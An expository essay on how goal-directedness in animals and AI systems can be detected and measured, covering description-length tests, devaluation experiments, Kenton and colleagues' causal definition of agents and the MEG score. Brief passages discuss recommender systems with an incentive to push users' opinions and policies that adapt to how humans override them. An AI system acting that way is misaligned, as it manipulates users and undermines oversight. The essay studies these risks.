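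This makes agency a matter of comparing description lengths. A system counts as an agent only if stating its goal and listing its errors takes less space than stating the best input-output rule and listing its exceptions. A short description isn't enough, since "always go left" is short and needs no goal.

### Six paths through a grid

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in the next cell in that direction. With four moves and six kinds of cell, it can face 24 situations. A deterministic rule assigns one of the four moves to each situation, so there are 4^24, or about 280 trillion, such rules. The device mixture also allows for random departures from these rules. The agent mixture has four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon.

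The scores below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Changing goal on the way, agent allowed to switch | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| The same path, agent not allowed to switch | 64.49 | 92.14 |
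| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The device mixture does well on the circles because it learns. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, the mixture gives each of the four moves a probability of 1/4. After the triangle has made the same move in that situation five times, the mixture gives that move a probability of 2/3.

For the straight path, the agent's score is better by 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85. Since e^6.85 is about 944, the triangle's moves are 944 times as probable under the agent mixture, and the probability that it is an agent is 944/945, or 0.999. For the wall-follower, the device's score is better by 25.46, so the probability that it is an agent is about 9 in a trillion. The paper prints a figure for this path that would imply about 3 in 100 million, which doesn't match its own likelihoods. The circles have a much smaller mismatch, and neither mismatch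 changes which description is more probable.

The triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon was very inefficient, but its path was still about 98,000 times as probable under the agent mixture. That balloon is hard to reach, so getting there at all is good evidence that the triangle was heading for it.

On the path with a change of goal, the triangle heads for one balloon and turns towards the green one before arriving. A model of an agent with one fixed goal predicts this so badly that the device model is favoured by a factor of about a trillion. If the agent can switch goals, the agent model is favoured by a factor of about 700 trillion. Each switch adds to the description length, by about ln 21 + ln 4 = 4.4 at step 20. If the triangle changed its goal every two or three steps, describing it as moving at random would soon be shorter, since a random choice among four moves adds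 ln 4, or 1.39, per step.

At that rate, a description that assumes random moves totals 138.6 over 100 steps, and both mixtures did slightly worse than that on the random path. The calculation still gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device, because both mixtures can imitate random behaviour and the device mixture happens to do so slightly better.

### How much depends on the observer

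Starting with equal probabilities is a choice, and an observer who instead thought that only one system in a thousand was an agent would give the triangle on the straight path a 0.49 probability of being one. The same observer would still be almost sure that the triangle on the path with a change of goal was an agent, because the evidence there is much stronger.

The list of goals matters more. *Agents and Devices* admits that it is tempting to say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", but argues that it seems less like an agent once we have the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". However, avoiding walls was not among the four goals, so the agent mixture could not have used it. The circling triangle might be patrolling, but patrolling was not on the list either.

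Adding possible goals leaves less weight for each one. Suppose the four balloons were among 10,000 equally likely goals, and the others explained none of the straight path. The agent's score would rise from 11.31 to 19.13, and the device would win with its lower score of 18.16. Further trips to the same balloon from new starting points would probably restore the agent's lead, because the penalty for singling out a goal applies only once.

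An observer can conclude that a system has a goal without knowing which one. For much of the path on which the goal changed, the calculation had ruled out the magenta balloon but could not distinguish between the other three. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that tests of goal-directedness also have trouble separating a goal from a more finely specified version of it. This problem matters less here, because the agent mixture adds up the support for all the candidate goals.

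### When the rule contains a planner

The four goals and 24 situations were a simplification. With the simplicity prior, the device mixture would include every program, and some programs contain a planner. "Work out the moves most likely to win at Go, and play them" is an input-output rule. It is longer than the goal "win at Go" only by the length of the planner, which *Agents and Devices* calls an interpreter. If the planner takes 5,000 bits, the agent description's advantage can never exceed 5,000 bits, however many games the observer watches.

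A lead of 5,000 bits would still be overwhelming. But the planner's length depends on the programming language, and the lead could shrink to almost nothing in a language with a built-in planner. The translation also works in the other direction, because a goal built to copy a rule, like the twitching robot's, is only a fixed number of bits longer than that rule.

The paper's remedy is a *speed prior*, which also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. A device with a planner inside is then penalised for the time it spends planning. The agent description isn't, because the calculation works out the best actions without counting the time this takes, so everything may start to look like an agent. To compensate, the paper suggests, for example, doubling the length penalty on goals, which would cut the weight of a 20-bit goal from one in a million to one in a trillion. It doesn't derive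 the size of this correction, so a verdict that depended on it would not mean much.

A later prediction method shows how easily a description of a device can come to include goals. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write short Python programs that might explain what someone was doing, then used Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fitted the behaviour. They reasoned that much everyday behaviour follows a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. Their method, ROTE, predicted actions up to 50% more accurately than competing methods, one of which inferred beliefs and goals. It also predicted human players' moves about as well as other people did.

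ROTE's results are weaker evidence for device descriptions than they appear. In one set of tests, ten hand-written programs produced the behaviour, which suits a method that looks for programs. Some of those programs searched for the best route to every green block, and one script that ROTE inferred in a household simulator amounted to "bring toys to chairs". These programs have the form of device descriptions, but each is organised around an outcome.

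McGregor and colleagues treat mechanical and goal-based descriptions as two explanations of the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses. If they are right, 0.999 measures how much better one description predicted the path than the other, given the observer's choices, and not the probability that the triangle is an agent.

### Training a classifier to do the comparison

Adding up the contributions of every possible goal is infeasible in a large environment, so Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to estimate the result. They generated some policies by drawing a random reward function and finding an optimal policy for it, and others by choosing actions at random. If a classifier assigns probability p that a policy came from optimising a reward function, the policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p). A policy with p = 0.8 scores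 4, meaning it is four times as likely to have come from optimising a random reward function as from random choice. To favour simpler goals, they also tried reward functions that gave rewards in only a few places.

In small deterministic environments with ten states, the best clue was whether a policy contained actions that left the system where it was, because optimal policies had fewer of them. When Xu and Rivera made the environments less structured by randomising the transitions, 10,000 reward functions led to almost as many different optimal policies, and no policy occurred more than three times. An optimal policy there would be hard to tell from a random one, so behaviour can reveal a goal only if the environment makes some policies useful for many goals.

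The classifiers also failed a check in a simulated taxi game. Xu and Rivera altered 70 to 80 of the actions in trained taxi policies so that the taxis got stuck in loops. The classifiers' scores should have dropped, but they hardly changed. In a test on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from 2023, a classifier could tell whether training had used feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on only one per text. That classifier used the model's activations, not its behaviour, and it detected a difference in training, which falls well short of detecting a goal.

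### Small choices and lucky tables

Kenton and colleagues object that a choice between left and right leaves nothing to compress, and we can show this exactly in their mouse example. Suppose a device has a fixed tendency to go right, and all strengths of that tendency are equally likely beforehand. A particular sequence of ten moves, eight of them to the right, then has probability 1/495. We calculated the same probability for an agent with an unknown error rate, because averaging over error rates gives the same result as averaging over tendencies. The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at one half, whatever it does and however long we watch.

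They also object that the method may count accidentally optimal systems as agents, using their pipe-blocking rock as the example. The rock is a weak counterexample, since "it stays where it is" is at least as short as any goal. A better counterexample would be a randomly filled lookup table that happened to match a strong Go player's moves. "It wants to win" would predict the table's moves much better than any short rule, so the method would count it as an agent.

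Such accidents are very rare when there is enough behaviour to observe. A table of random moves in the grid would match a given five-step route about once in a thousand tries, and a given 19-step route about once in 275 billion. A table that someone copied from a good player is much more likely, and an outside observer couldn't tell it from the player until the rules changed.

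## Would the system act differently if its actions had different effects?

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have changed the consequences of animals' actions to find out whether a rat presses a lever because it wants the food or only out of habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives two criteria for goal-directed behaviour: it should reflect knowledge of what the action leads to, and the animal should want that outcome when it acts. Experimenters can test these criteria by training an animal and then changing either the value of the outcome or whether the action still produces it.

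### Rats, levers and spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed the value of the outcome. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a different food for free. They then made one group averse to the food it had worked for and the other averse to the free food. The earned food was sucrose pellets, and the experimenters created the aversion by pairing the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

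The rats then returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, so they could not learn during the test that pressing now brought something nasty. Those with an aversion to the earned food still pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. They must have combined two things they had learnt separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are disgusting. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and their aversions were about equally strong.

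Psychologists call this *outcome devaluation*. In *contingency degradation*, the food stays attractive but pressing no longer makes it more likely. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of how much an action matters:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

In the rat experiment in *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, the first lever press in any second had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. The experimenters then began delivering one kind of pellet with the same probability in every second without a press. Pressing the lever for that kind no longer raised the chance of getting one (ΔP fell from 0.05 to 0), so the rats could get just as many by sitting still.

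*Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* describes mice that were trained to press a lever for food and then given food at random, about every 80 seconds, whatever they did. After eight days they pressed the lever much less but went to the food tray as often as before, so they still wanted the food and had cut back only on the action that no longer helped them get it.

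Long practice can make an animal insensitive to both kinds of change. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, a press produced a drink only after an interval averaging 30 seconds. This stage lasted two days for some mice and seven for the others. Before a ten-minute test without rewards, each mouse had 45 minutes of free access either to the flavour it had worked for or to the other one. The briefly trained mice pressed less if they had just filled up on the flavour they had worked for, while the overtrained mice pressed about as much either way.

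Manusky and colleagues also reversed the effect of pressing. A drink now came every 20 seconds without a press, but each press restarted the 20-second wait, so a mouse got the most drinks by not pressing at all. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and got fewer drinks. When the researchers suppressed the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region known to support habits, overtrained mice adjusted to both changes.

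Overtraining doesn't always have this effect. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that in many studies, actions did not become habits even after extensive training. In people, one well-known experiment found the effect, but three later studies failed to replicate it. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students to press keys for money, for either one day or three, and then made one of the outcomes cost them money. The amount of training made no difference. Students who kept pressing for the costly outcome were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions about its new value. In the earlier studies, which used food, people were more likely to appear to act out of habit if the food had lost less of its appeal to them.

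If behaviour doesn't change, the system may be insensitive to consequences, or it may not have registered the change. Balleine and colleagues saw both possibilities in the same rats. They taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for a sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and injected some with lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The next day, compared with rats injected six hours later, these rats performed the second action less but the first just as much. In another experiment, the rats cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sugar solution again and found they now disliked it.

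### From levers to causal models

In a 2023 paper in *Artificial Intelligence*, Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. To make the definition exact, they use causal models with two kinds of variable, which their example of a mouse on ice can illustrate.

The three *object-level* variables describe what happens in one round. They are the mouse's choice of left or right, the square it ends up in, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism* variable, which fixes how it depends on its direct causes. The mechanism behind the mouse's position is the ice, described by the probability *p* that the mouse moves the way it chose. The mechanism behind getting the cheese is the probability *q* that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy.

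If an experimenter carries the mouse to the left-hand square in a single round, that is an object-level intervention. It doesn't change the mouse's policy, because the mouse had no chance to prepare for it. Making the floor more slippery for hundreds of rounds is a mechanism intervention, and a mouse that learns from earlier rounds can adapt to it.

Scientists who build causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. For example, the law that relates altitude to air temperature wouldn't change if a country had more mountains. A mouse that learns breaks this assumption, because its policy changes when the ice or the odds of finding cheese change. So if changing one mechanism changes another, that is a sign that an agent may be present.

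The table shows what the mouse can expect under four combinations of ice and cheese odds.

| Moves as chosen (*p*) | Cheese on the right (*q*) | Going right earns | Going left earns | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Reversing either mechanism reverses the best choice, but reversing both leaves it unchanged. A smaller change might not show whether the mouse adapts. If the mouse moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.6, going right would still earn 0.58 on average, so even a perfectly rational mouse would keep going right.

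### Finding the decision and the goal

The first of Kenton and colleagues' procedures, Algorithm 1, draws the causal graph from experiments and labels some of its arrows:

1. Take two variables, W and V. Hold all the others fixed from outside and set W to different values. If V ever responds, draw an arrow from W to V.
2. Do this for every ordered pair of variables, mechanisms included.
3. For each arrow from W's mechanism to V's mechanism, cut W off from whatever it affects, by changing the rules for those variables so that they ignore W. If V's mechanism still responds to W's, mark the arrow as *terminal*.
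4. Then reconnect W and cut V off from whatever it affects. If V's mechanism still responds to W's, remove the mark.

Only seven of the 30 ordered pairs of the mouse's six variables have arrows. One arrow runs from choice to position, and another from position to cheese. Three more each connect a mechanism to its own variable. The last two run to the policy, one from the ice and one from the cheese odds, and only these two need labels.

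The experimenter first tests whether the arrow from the ice to the policy is terminal, by giving the mouse cheese in half the rounds, wherever it ends up. The mouse's position then no longer affects whether it gets cheese. Going left and going right both earn 0.5 on average, however slippery the floor is, so the mouse stops responding to the ice. The arrow is not terminal, because the mouse's position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

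Nothing else in the model depends on the cheese, so step 3 has nothing to cut for the cheese odds. The policy still responds to them, and the arrow gets its mark. In step 4, the experimenter cuts the choice off from the position by tossing a coin to decide which square the mouse lands in. Both choices then earn 0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5, whatever the value of *q*. The mouse no longer has a reason to respond to the cheese odds, so the arrow keeps its mark.

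Algorithm 2 uses the labels to classify each variable. A variable is a *decision* if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a *utility* if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here the choice is a decision, the cheese is its utility, and the position is a chance variable. The experimenter did not have to know in advance that the mouse was an agent or that it wanted cheese.

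Step 4 matters because a system can respond to a change without acting for the sake of its effects. A mouse might turn by reflex towards whichever side has usually smelt of cheese. If the cheese moves to the left, the mouse will start turning left. But it will also turn left when a coin toss determines where the mouse ends up, whichever way it turns, so the arrow loses its mark and the turn doesn't count as a decision. Powers's test, which disturbs a variable to see whether a system holds it steady, doesn't check whether the response depends on being useful.

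### When the procedure is guaranteed to work

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct graph, with every decision, utility and agent in its place, if five assumptions hold:

- *Each agent forms one connected group, separate from the others.* Every group of linked decisions and utilities must belong to exactly one agent. If a person and a robot assistant share one utility, the algorithm merges them into a single agent. If an agent can influence its own utility only through another agent's reaction to its policy, the algorithm overlooks it.
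- *Agents always do what is best for them*, after every change to the mechanisms. An overtrained mouse that goes on pressing breaks this assumption, and the arrow that should point to its policy never appears.
- *Agents break ties in a fixed way.* If a mouse with nothing at stake kept turning towards the likelier side, step 4 would treat it like the mouse with the reflex and remove the mark.
- *Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows point to.* If some other process adapted in the same way, the algorithm would call it a decision.
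- *The experimenter can give any variable any rule.* An experimenter who can only lower *p* from 0.75 to 0.6 will miss the influence of the ice.

Weaker conditions are enough to find a particular decision. The model must include something the agent cares about, or a means to it. The experimenter must be able to change that thing enough to alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to learn about the change. Under these conditions, the algorithm may also mislabel other things as decisions.

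If a system contains perfectly rational agents, the theorem guarantees that the algorithms will find them. This is less helpful with a real animal or a trained network, where the experimenter doesn't know whether the theorem's assumptions hold. In these cases, an arrow in the graph is fairly good evidence of adaptation, but a missing arrow may only mean that the change was too small or that the system didn't learn of it.

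### Clicks, critics and overrides

Kenton and colleagues mainly use the method to correct diagrams that researchers had drawn by intuition. One of these concerns systems that recommend videos or articles. If such a system is rewarded for clicks, it may push people towards more extreme opinions, because people with extreme opinions are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. In the diagram for this proposal, the system had no incentive to change anyone's mind.

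But engineers would often build the user model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they were shown, the model's predictions would change, and so would the policy trained on them. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the system would be influencing people in a goal-directed way after all. The original claim may still hold if the engineers get the predictions another way, but the diagram without mechanisms looks the same in both cases.

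The second correction concerns *actor-critic* learning, in which one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. The algorithms find two agents, an actor whose utility is the critic's estimate and a critic whose utility is the accuracy of that estimate. Treating only the critic as an agent, which may seem natural, wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence the reward it is trained to obtain. A coarser model that leaves out the critic's estimates shows a single agent pursuing the reward. Both models are accurate, so the number of agents in a system depends on how much detail the model includes.

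In a third example, a human can override a system's actions. The algorithm draws an arrow from the override rule to the system's policy, because a system that knows how people will override it can usually do better by taking this into account. A safety researcher can treat this arrow as a warning that the policy may depend on how people supervise the system.

### The thermostat and its maker

The pipe-blocking rock by itself fails the test. But if a plumber had picked it to fit, the plumber and the rock together would pass, since the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe.

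Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat is not an agent, because it would not act differently if its actions had different effects. If someone changed the heater so that it cooled the room, a thermostat set to 20 degrees would still switch it on whenever the room was colder than that, and the room would get even colder. But the thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

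They treat a frozen policy the same way. Reinforcement learning would have produced a different policy in an environment where actions had different effects, so the training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally doesn't because it can't adapt. Butlin, by contrast, counts a frozen DQN as an agent because of how it learnt.

In Kenton and colleagues' view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. But this doesn't tell us what the finished agent will do. If engineers retrained DQN with the key in a new place, the new network would head for that place, which shows that the training process is sensitive to where the points are. The old network might still walk to the empty corner. If the test includes the creation process, very simple objects can also pass. A bottle cap's designer would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle, so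 the cap and its designer pass the test together, although hardly anyone would say that the cap has a goal.

### A frozen model that adapts

A language-model agent can adapt to a change in what its actions do without being retrained. Its weights are frozen while it works, but it can read a record of what it has done so far, unlike the usual example of a frozen policy, a network that plays one game with no information about earlier rounds. Suppose the agent has one tool that restores files and another that deletes them, and an experimenter secretly swaps their effects. The agent calls the tool that used to restore files, gets output showing that a file has vanished, and uses the other tool from then on.

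An appendix to the paper suggests how to classify this case. Kenton and colleagues consider a *bandit algorithm*, a program that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts, like a gambler in front of several slot machines. The program's code never changes, but its choice in each round depends on earlier payouts. If someone permanently changes one option's odds of paying out, the program's choices shift, and Algorithm 2 labels the choice a decision and the payout a utility. If a fixed program with a memory can be an agent, then a language model with fixed weights can be one too, because its context serves as a memory.

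Whether the frozen model counts as an agent thus depends on how we define its policy. The weights fix the complete rule that maps every possible history to an action, so a policy in that sense never changes. A policy can also mean the way the model acts at a given stage of a task, which changes as the context fills up. This second definition is more useful for predicting what a language-model agent will do when an action stops working, but the answer it gives applies only to that stage. An agent that has lost its record of the swap may go back to using the wrong tool.

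A language model is also easier to inform of a change than a mouse is. Kenton and colleagues point out that people can simply be told, and an experimenter can likewise write "the tools have been swapped" in the prompt. But the model might then switch tools only because it treats the sentence as an instruction. Step 4 of Algorithm 1 suggests a control in which the experimenter also makes it clear that neither tool can affect the task. If the model still switches, the switch probably has little to do with getting the task done.

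### Who chooses the variables?

When Kenton and colleagues presented the paper on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, Ryan Carey objected that the method works only if someone has already divided the world into object-level variables and mechanisms, and nature doesn't come divided that way. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it represents a wish to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition mainly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

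Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, agreed that the method relies on the division but replied that repetition provides a natural way to draw it. If the same situation recurs, the object-level variables are what happens in each round, and the mechanisms are what stays the same from round to round until something changes it. This works well for bandits and laboratory mice, but less well for a person who sees the experimenter move the cheese and changes plans mid-round.

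Everitt answered that evolution would have given humans another reflex in other surroundings, so he attributed the decision to evolution, and he said the same of the ant. He distinguished both from "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. Separating the bottle cap from the mouse would require this distinction, but Everitt described his thoughts on it as half-developed.

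Even when the mechanisms are settled, the labels depend on which variables the model includes. In the paper's example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory makes the thermometer from it, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out the reading, the thermometer becomes the utility, as though the designer wanted that kind of thermometer for its own sake. Kenton expects that such changes can alter the labels and the number of agents, but not whether there is any agency. This is reasonable as long as the model keeps something the agent cares about or a means to it. For example, a model of the mouse that included only its choice would show no agent.

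Another commenter asked how much work the procedure would take. Kenton estimated that the work grows with the square of the number of variables, because each pair must be tested. But to rule out an arrow, the published procedure must also try every combination of values for the other variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 380 ordered pairs, and each could require 262,144 combinations. The paper mentions faster methods that rely on further assumptions, and Kenton suggested merging variables. Everitt considered the practical algorithms almost irrelevant because he valued the work for clarifying concepts, and for that it is enough that someone could run the experiment in principle.

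An experimenter also has to decide how much adaptation is enough. Algorithm 1 draws an arrow if a mechanism responds at all, so a mouse that now goes right in 79% of rounds instead of 80% gets the same arrow as one that has switched sides completely. Detecting such a small shift reliably would take many thousands of rounds. Manusky and colleagues instead scored each mouse by dividing its presses on the day its own flavour had lost its appeal by its total presses over both test days. A mouse that pressed 20 times on that day and 60 times on the other would score 0.25. A score of 0.5 meant no sensitivity, and lower scores meant more sensitivity. MacDermott and colleagues later combined causal models with a graded measure of how well a given goal predicts what a system does.

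## How can the degree of goal-directedness be measured?

A mouse that goes to the cheese eight times in ten seems less goal-directed than one that always does, and more goal-directed than one that wanders at random. Kenton and colleagues' causal definition can't capture these differences because it only sorts variables into decisions and non-decisions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore proposed a graded measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that the system pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it chooses at random.

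MacDermott and colleagues assume only that the system attains a certain expected utility and is otherwise as random as possible. They do not assume that it pursues its goal perfectly, because few systems do, and a single wrong turn would refute the assumption that a system seeks cheese perfectly. The assumption of randomness follows the *principle of maximum entropy*, which is to choose the most random probability distribution that fits what the observer knows, because any other distribution would add assumptions without evidence.

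### From a utility function to a score

The calculation has four steps:

1. List every expected utility that some policy could attain.
2. For each one, find the most random policy that attains it.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the system's actions, as measured by log-likelihood.
4. Subtract the log-likelihood of guessing at random.

As a formula:

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

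Here π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows it. The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is what the system observes before a decision, |D| is the number of options it has in that decision, and the maximum is over the policies π_maxent from step 2.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and each is equally likely. It goes to the cheese with probability 0.8. The utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. For a single decision, the policies from step 2 all have the same form:

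π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

The sum is over all available actions d′, and β is the *rationality parameter*. If β is 0, the policy chooses every action with equal probability. As β grows, the policy chooses the best action more reliably, and if β is negative, it favours the worst action.

Under this policy, the odds of going to the cheese are e^β to e^−β, or e^(2β) to 1. The mouse's odds are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1, so the best prediction has β = ln 2, about 0.69. Its average log-likelihood is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting by coin toss gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

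The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

| Mouse | Chance of getting the cheese | β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 1 | ∞ | 0.69 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 0.8 | ln 2 | 0.19 |
| Always turns right | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Usually avoids the cheese | 0.2 | −ln 2 | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0 | −∞ | 0.69 |

Under MEG, behavior can be regular without being goal-directed. The mouse that always turns right is perfectly predictable, but it scores 0 because no preference about cheese helps to predict its turns.

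The table also shows that a mouse that avoids cheese scores as high as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because either pattern is unlikely to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who disagrees can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. The sign matters a great deal if the outcome is a patient's recovery, because it distinguishes a system that promotes recovery from one that prevents it.

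In a Markov decision process, the policy that predicts best always has the same expected utility as the system, and nothing else about the system's behaviour affects the score. Suppose a mouse always gets the cheese when it is on the right, but only 60% of the time when it is on the left. It succeeds 80% of the time overall, so it too scores 0.19, although its mistakes follow a pattern. MEG therefore measures achievement, adjusted for how easily random behaviour could achieve as much. A mouse that tries hard but has a poor sense of smell gets the same score as a half-hearted mouse with a good sense of smell if they succeed equally often. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness is meant to separate such cases by comparing what a system does with what it is able to do.

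An observer who has only recordings of the system can estimate MEG by averaging over them instead of using the policy itself. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but that is true only if β is fixed in advance. If the observer fits β to the same recordings, chance patterns raise the score. A mouse that chooses by tossing a coin has a true MEG of 0, but its estimated score over ten rounds is never below 0 and averages about 0.05. The error shrinks as the observer records more rounds.

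### What the definition guarantees

Multiplying every utility by two, or adding five to each, doesn't change which outcomes a system prefers, so it shouldn't change the score. MacDermott and colleagues prove that it doesn't change a system's MEG score. They developed MEG from *maximum causal entropy*, a method for inferring utility functions from behaviour. That method lacks this property when someone inserts a utility function and leaves β at 1. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities then changes the log-likelihood from −0.13 to −0.018, even though the mouse's behaviour is the same. For the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, it changes the log-likelihood from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than predicting by coin toss. With MEG, doubling the utilities halves the best β, and the predictions stay the same. The theorem also covers multiplication by a negative number,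 which is why seeking and avoiding get equal scores.

MEG is never negative, because the observer can always predict with the uniformly random policy. Its upper limit is the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options at each decision. This limit is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 138.6 for 100 choices among four. A system reaches the limit if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. If two of four moves are equally good, a system that always makes one of them scores 0.69 for that decision instead of 1.39, since it could more easily have done well by accident. Raw scores from tasks of different sizes are not comparable, because a longer task gives a system more chances to provide evidence of its goal.

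A system that can't affect an outcome has a goal-directedness score of 0 for that outcome. All its policies have the same expected utility, and the most random one chooses uniformly among actions, so assuming the system has the goal predicts its behavior no better than assuming it acts at random.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call *pseudo-terminal goals*. If a system's decisions D provide no further information about a later outcome T once we know some intermediate variables S, then the system's MEG with respect to S is at least as high as its MEG with respect to T.

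For example, suppose that a mouse survives the night with probability 0.9 if it has eaten cheese and 0.5 if it hasn't, and that nothing else it does affects its survival. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, we can value cheese at 0.9 and no cheese at 0.5. Every policy then has the same expected utility whether the goal is survival or cheese, so the two goals predict the same behavior. The proof extends this to any S and T by giving each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow it.

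This means that an observer doesn't have to wait for the distant consequences of a system's actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that any system with goals for next week must also appear to have goals for tomorrow. But this holds only if the variables measured tomorrow include every route by which today's actions affect next week. If the mouse could also survive by hiding from a cat, an observer who recorded only the cheese might miss its efforts to survive. The theorem also shows that MEG can't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese for its own sake from one that wants it only in order to survive.

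### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' tastes but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on certain target variables. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the class has only three distinct functions, because scale doesn't matter: the mouse may prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent.

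The target variables may include things that the system can't influence, such as the instructions it receives. Suppose people ask a robot for tea half the time and for coffee half the time, and it always brings the right drink. If the utility function can depend only on the drink, the robot scores 0, since it brings each drink equally often. If the function can also depend on the request, the robot scores the maximum of 0.69. Similarly, an observer who left out the instructions would underestimate the goal-directedness of a language-model agent that does whatever its user asks.

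### Two algorithms

For a task with many steps, finding the most random policy takes more work, because an action now affects which options are open later. MacDermott and colleagues use *soft value iteration*, which works backwards from the last step. The value of an action is its immediate utility plus the expected value of the state it leads to. To value a state, the method combines the values of the actions available there:

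V(s) = (1/β) × log Σ exp(β × Q(d, s))

Here Q(d, s) is the value of action d in state s. With a large β, V is close to the value of the best action. With a smaller β, having several good actions also raises V. If β is 1 and two actions are worth 1 each, V is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. The extra 0.69 arises because a policy that is as random as possible benefits from states where many choices turn out well.

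For a known utility function, the first algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Use soft value iteration to find the policy for the current β.
2. Compare the system's expected utility with that policy's.
3. Raise β if the system does better, and lower it if the system does worse.

The mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If β starts at 0 and changes by the full difference at each step, its values are 0, 0.60, 0.66, 0.68 and so on, approaching ln 2. The procedure can't get stuck before then, because the prediction score has a single peak as β varies. For a mouse that always succeeds, β keeps rising, and the score approaches 0.69 without reaching it.

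If the utility function is unknown, the second algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters θ along with β. Roughly, it raises the utility of states that the system visits more often than the model predicts and lowers the utility of those it visits less often. Because of a misprint, the published listing sets the new θ to β plus the adjustment instead of the old θ plus the adjustment. Since the network may not find the best utility function, the result is only a lower bound on the true MEG.

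### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the system one square above where its move would have taken it. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square, and −1 for any other square.

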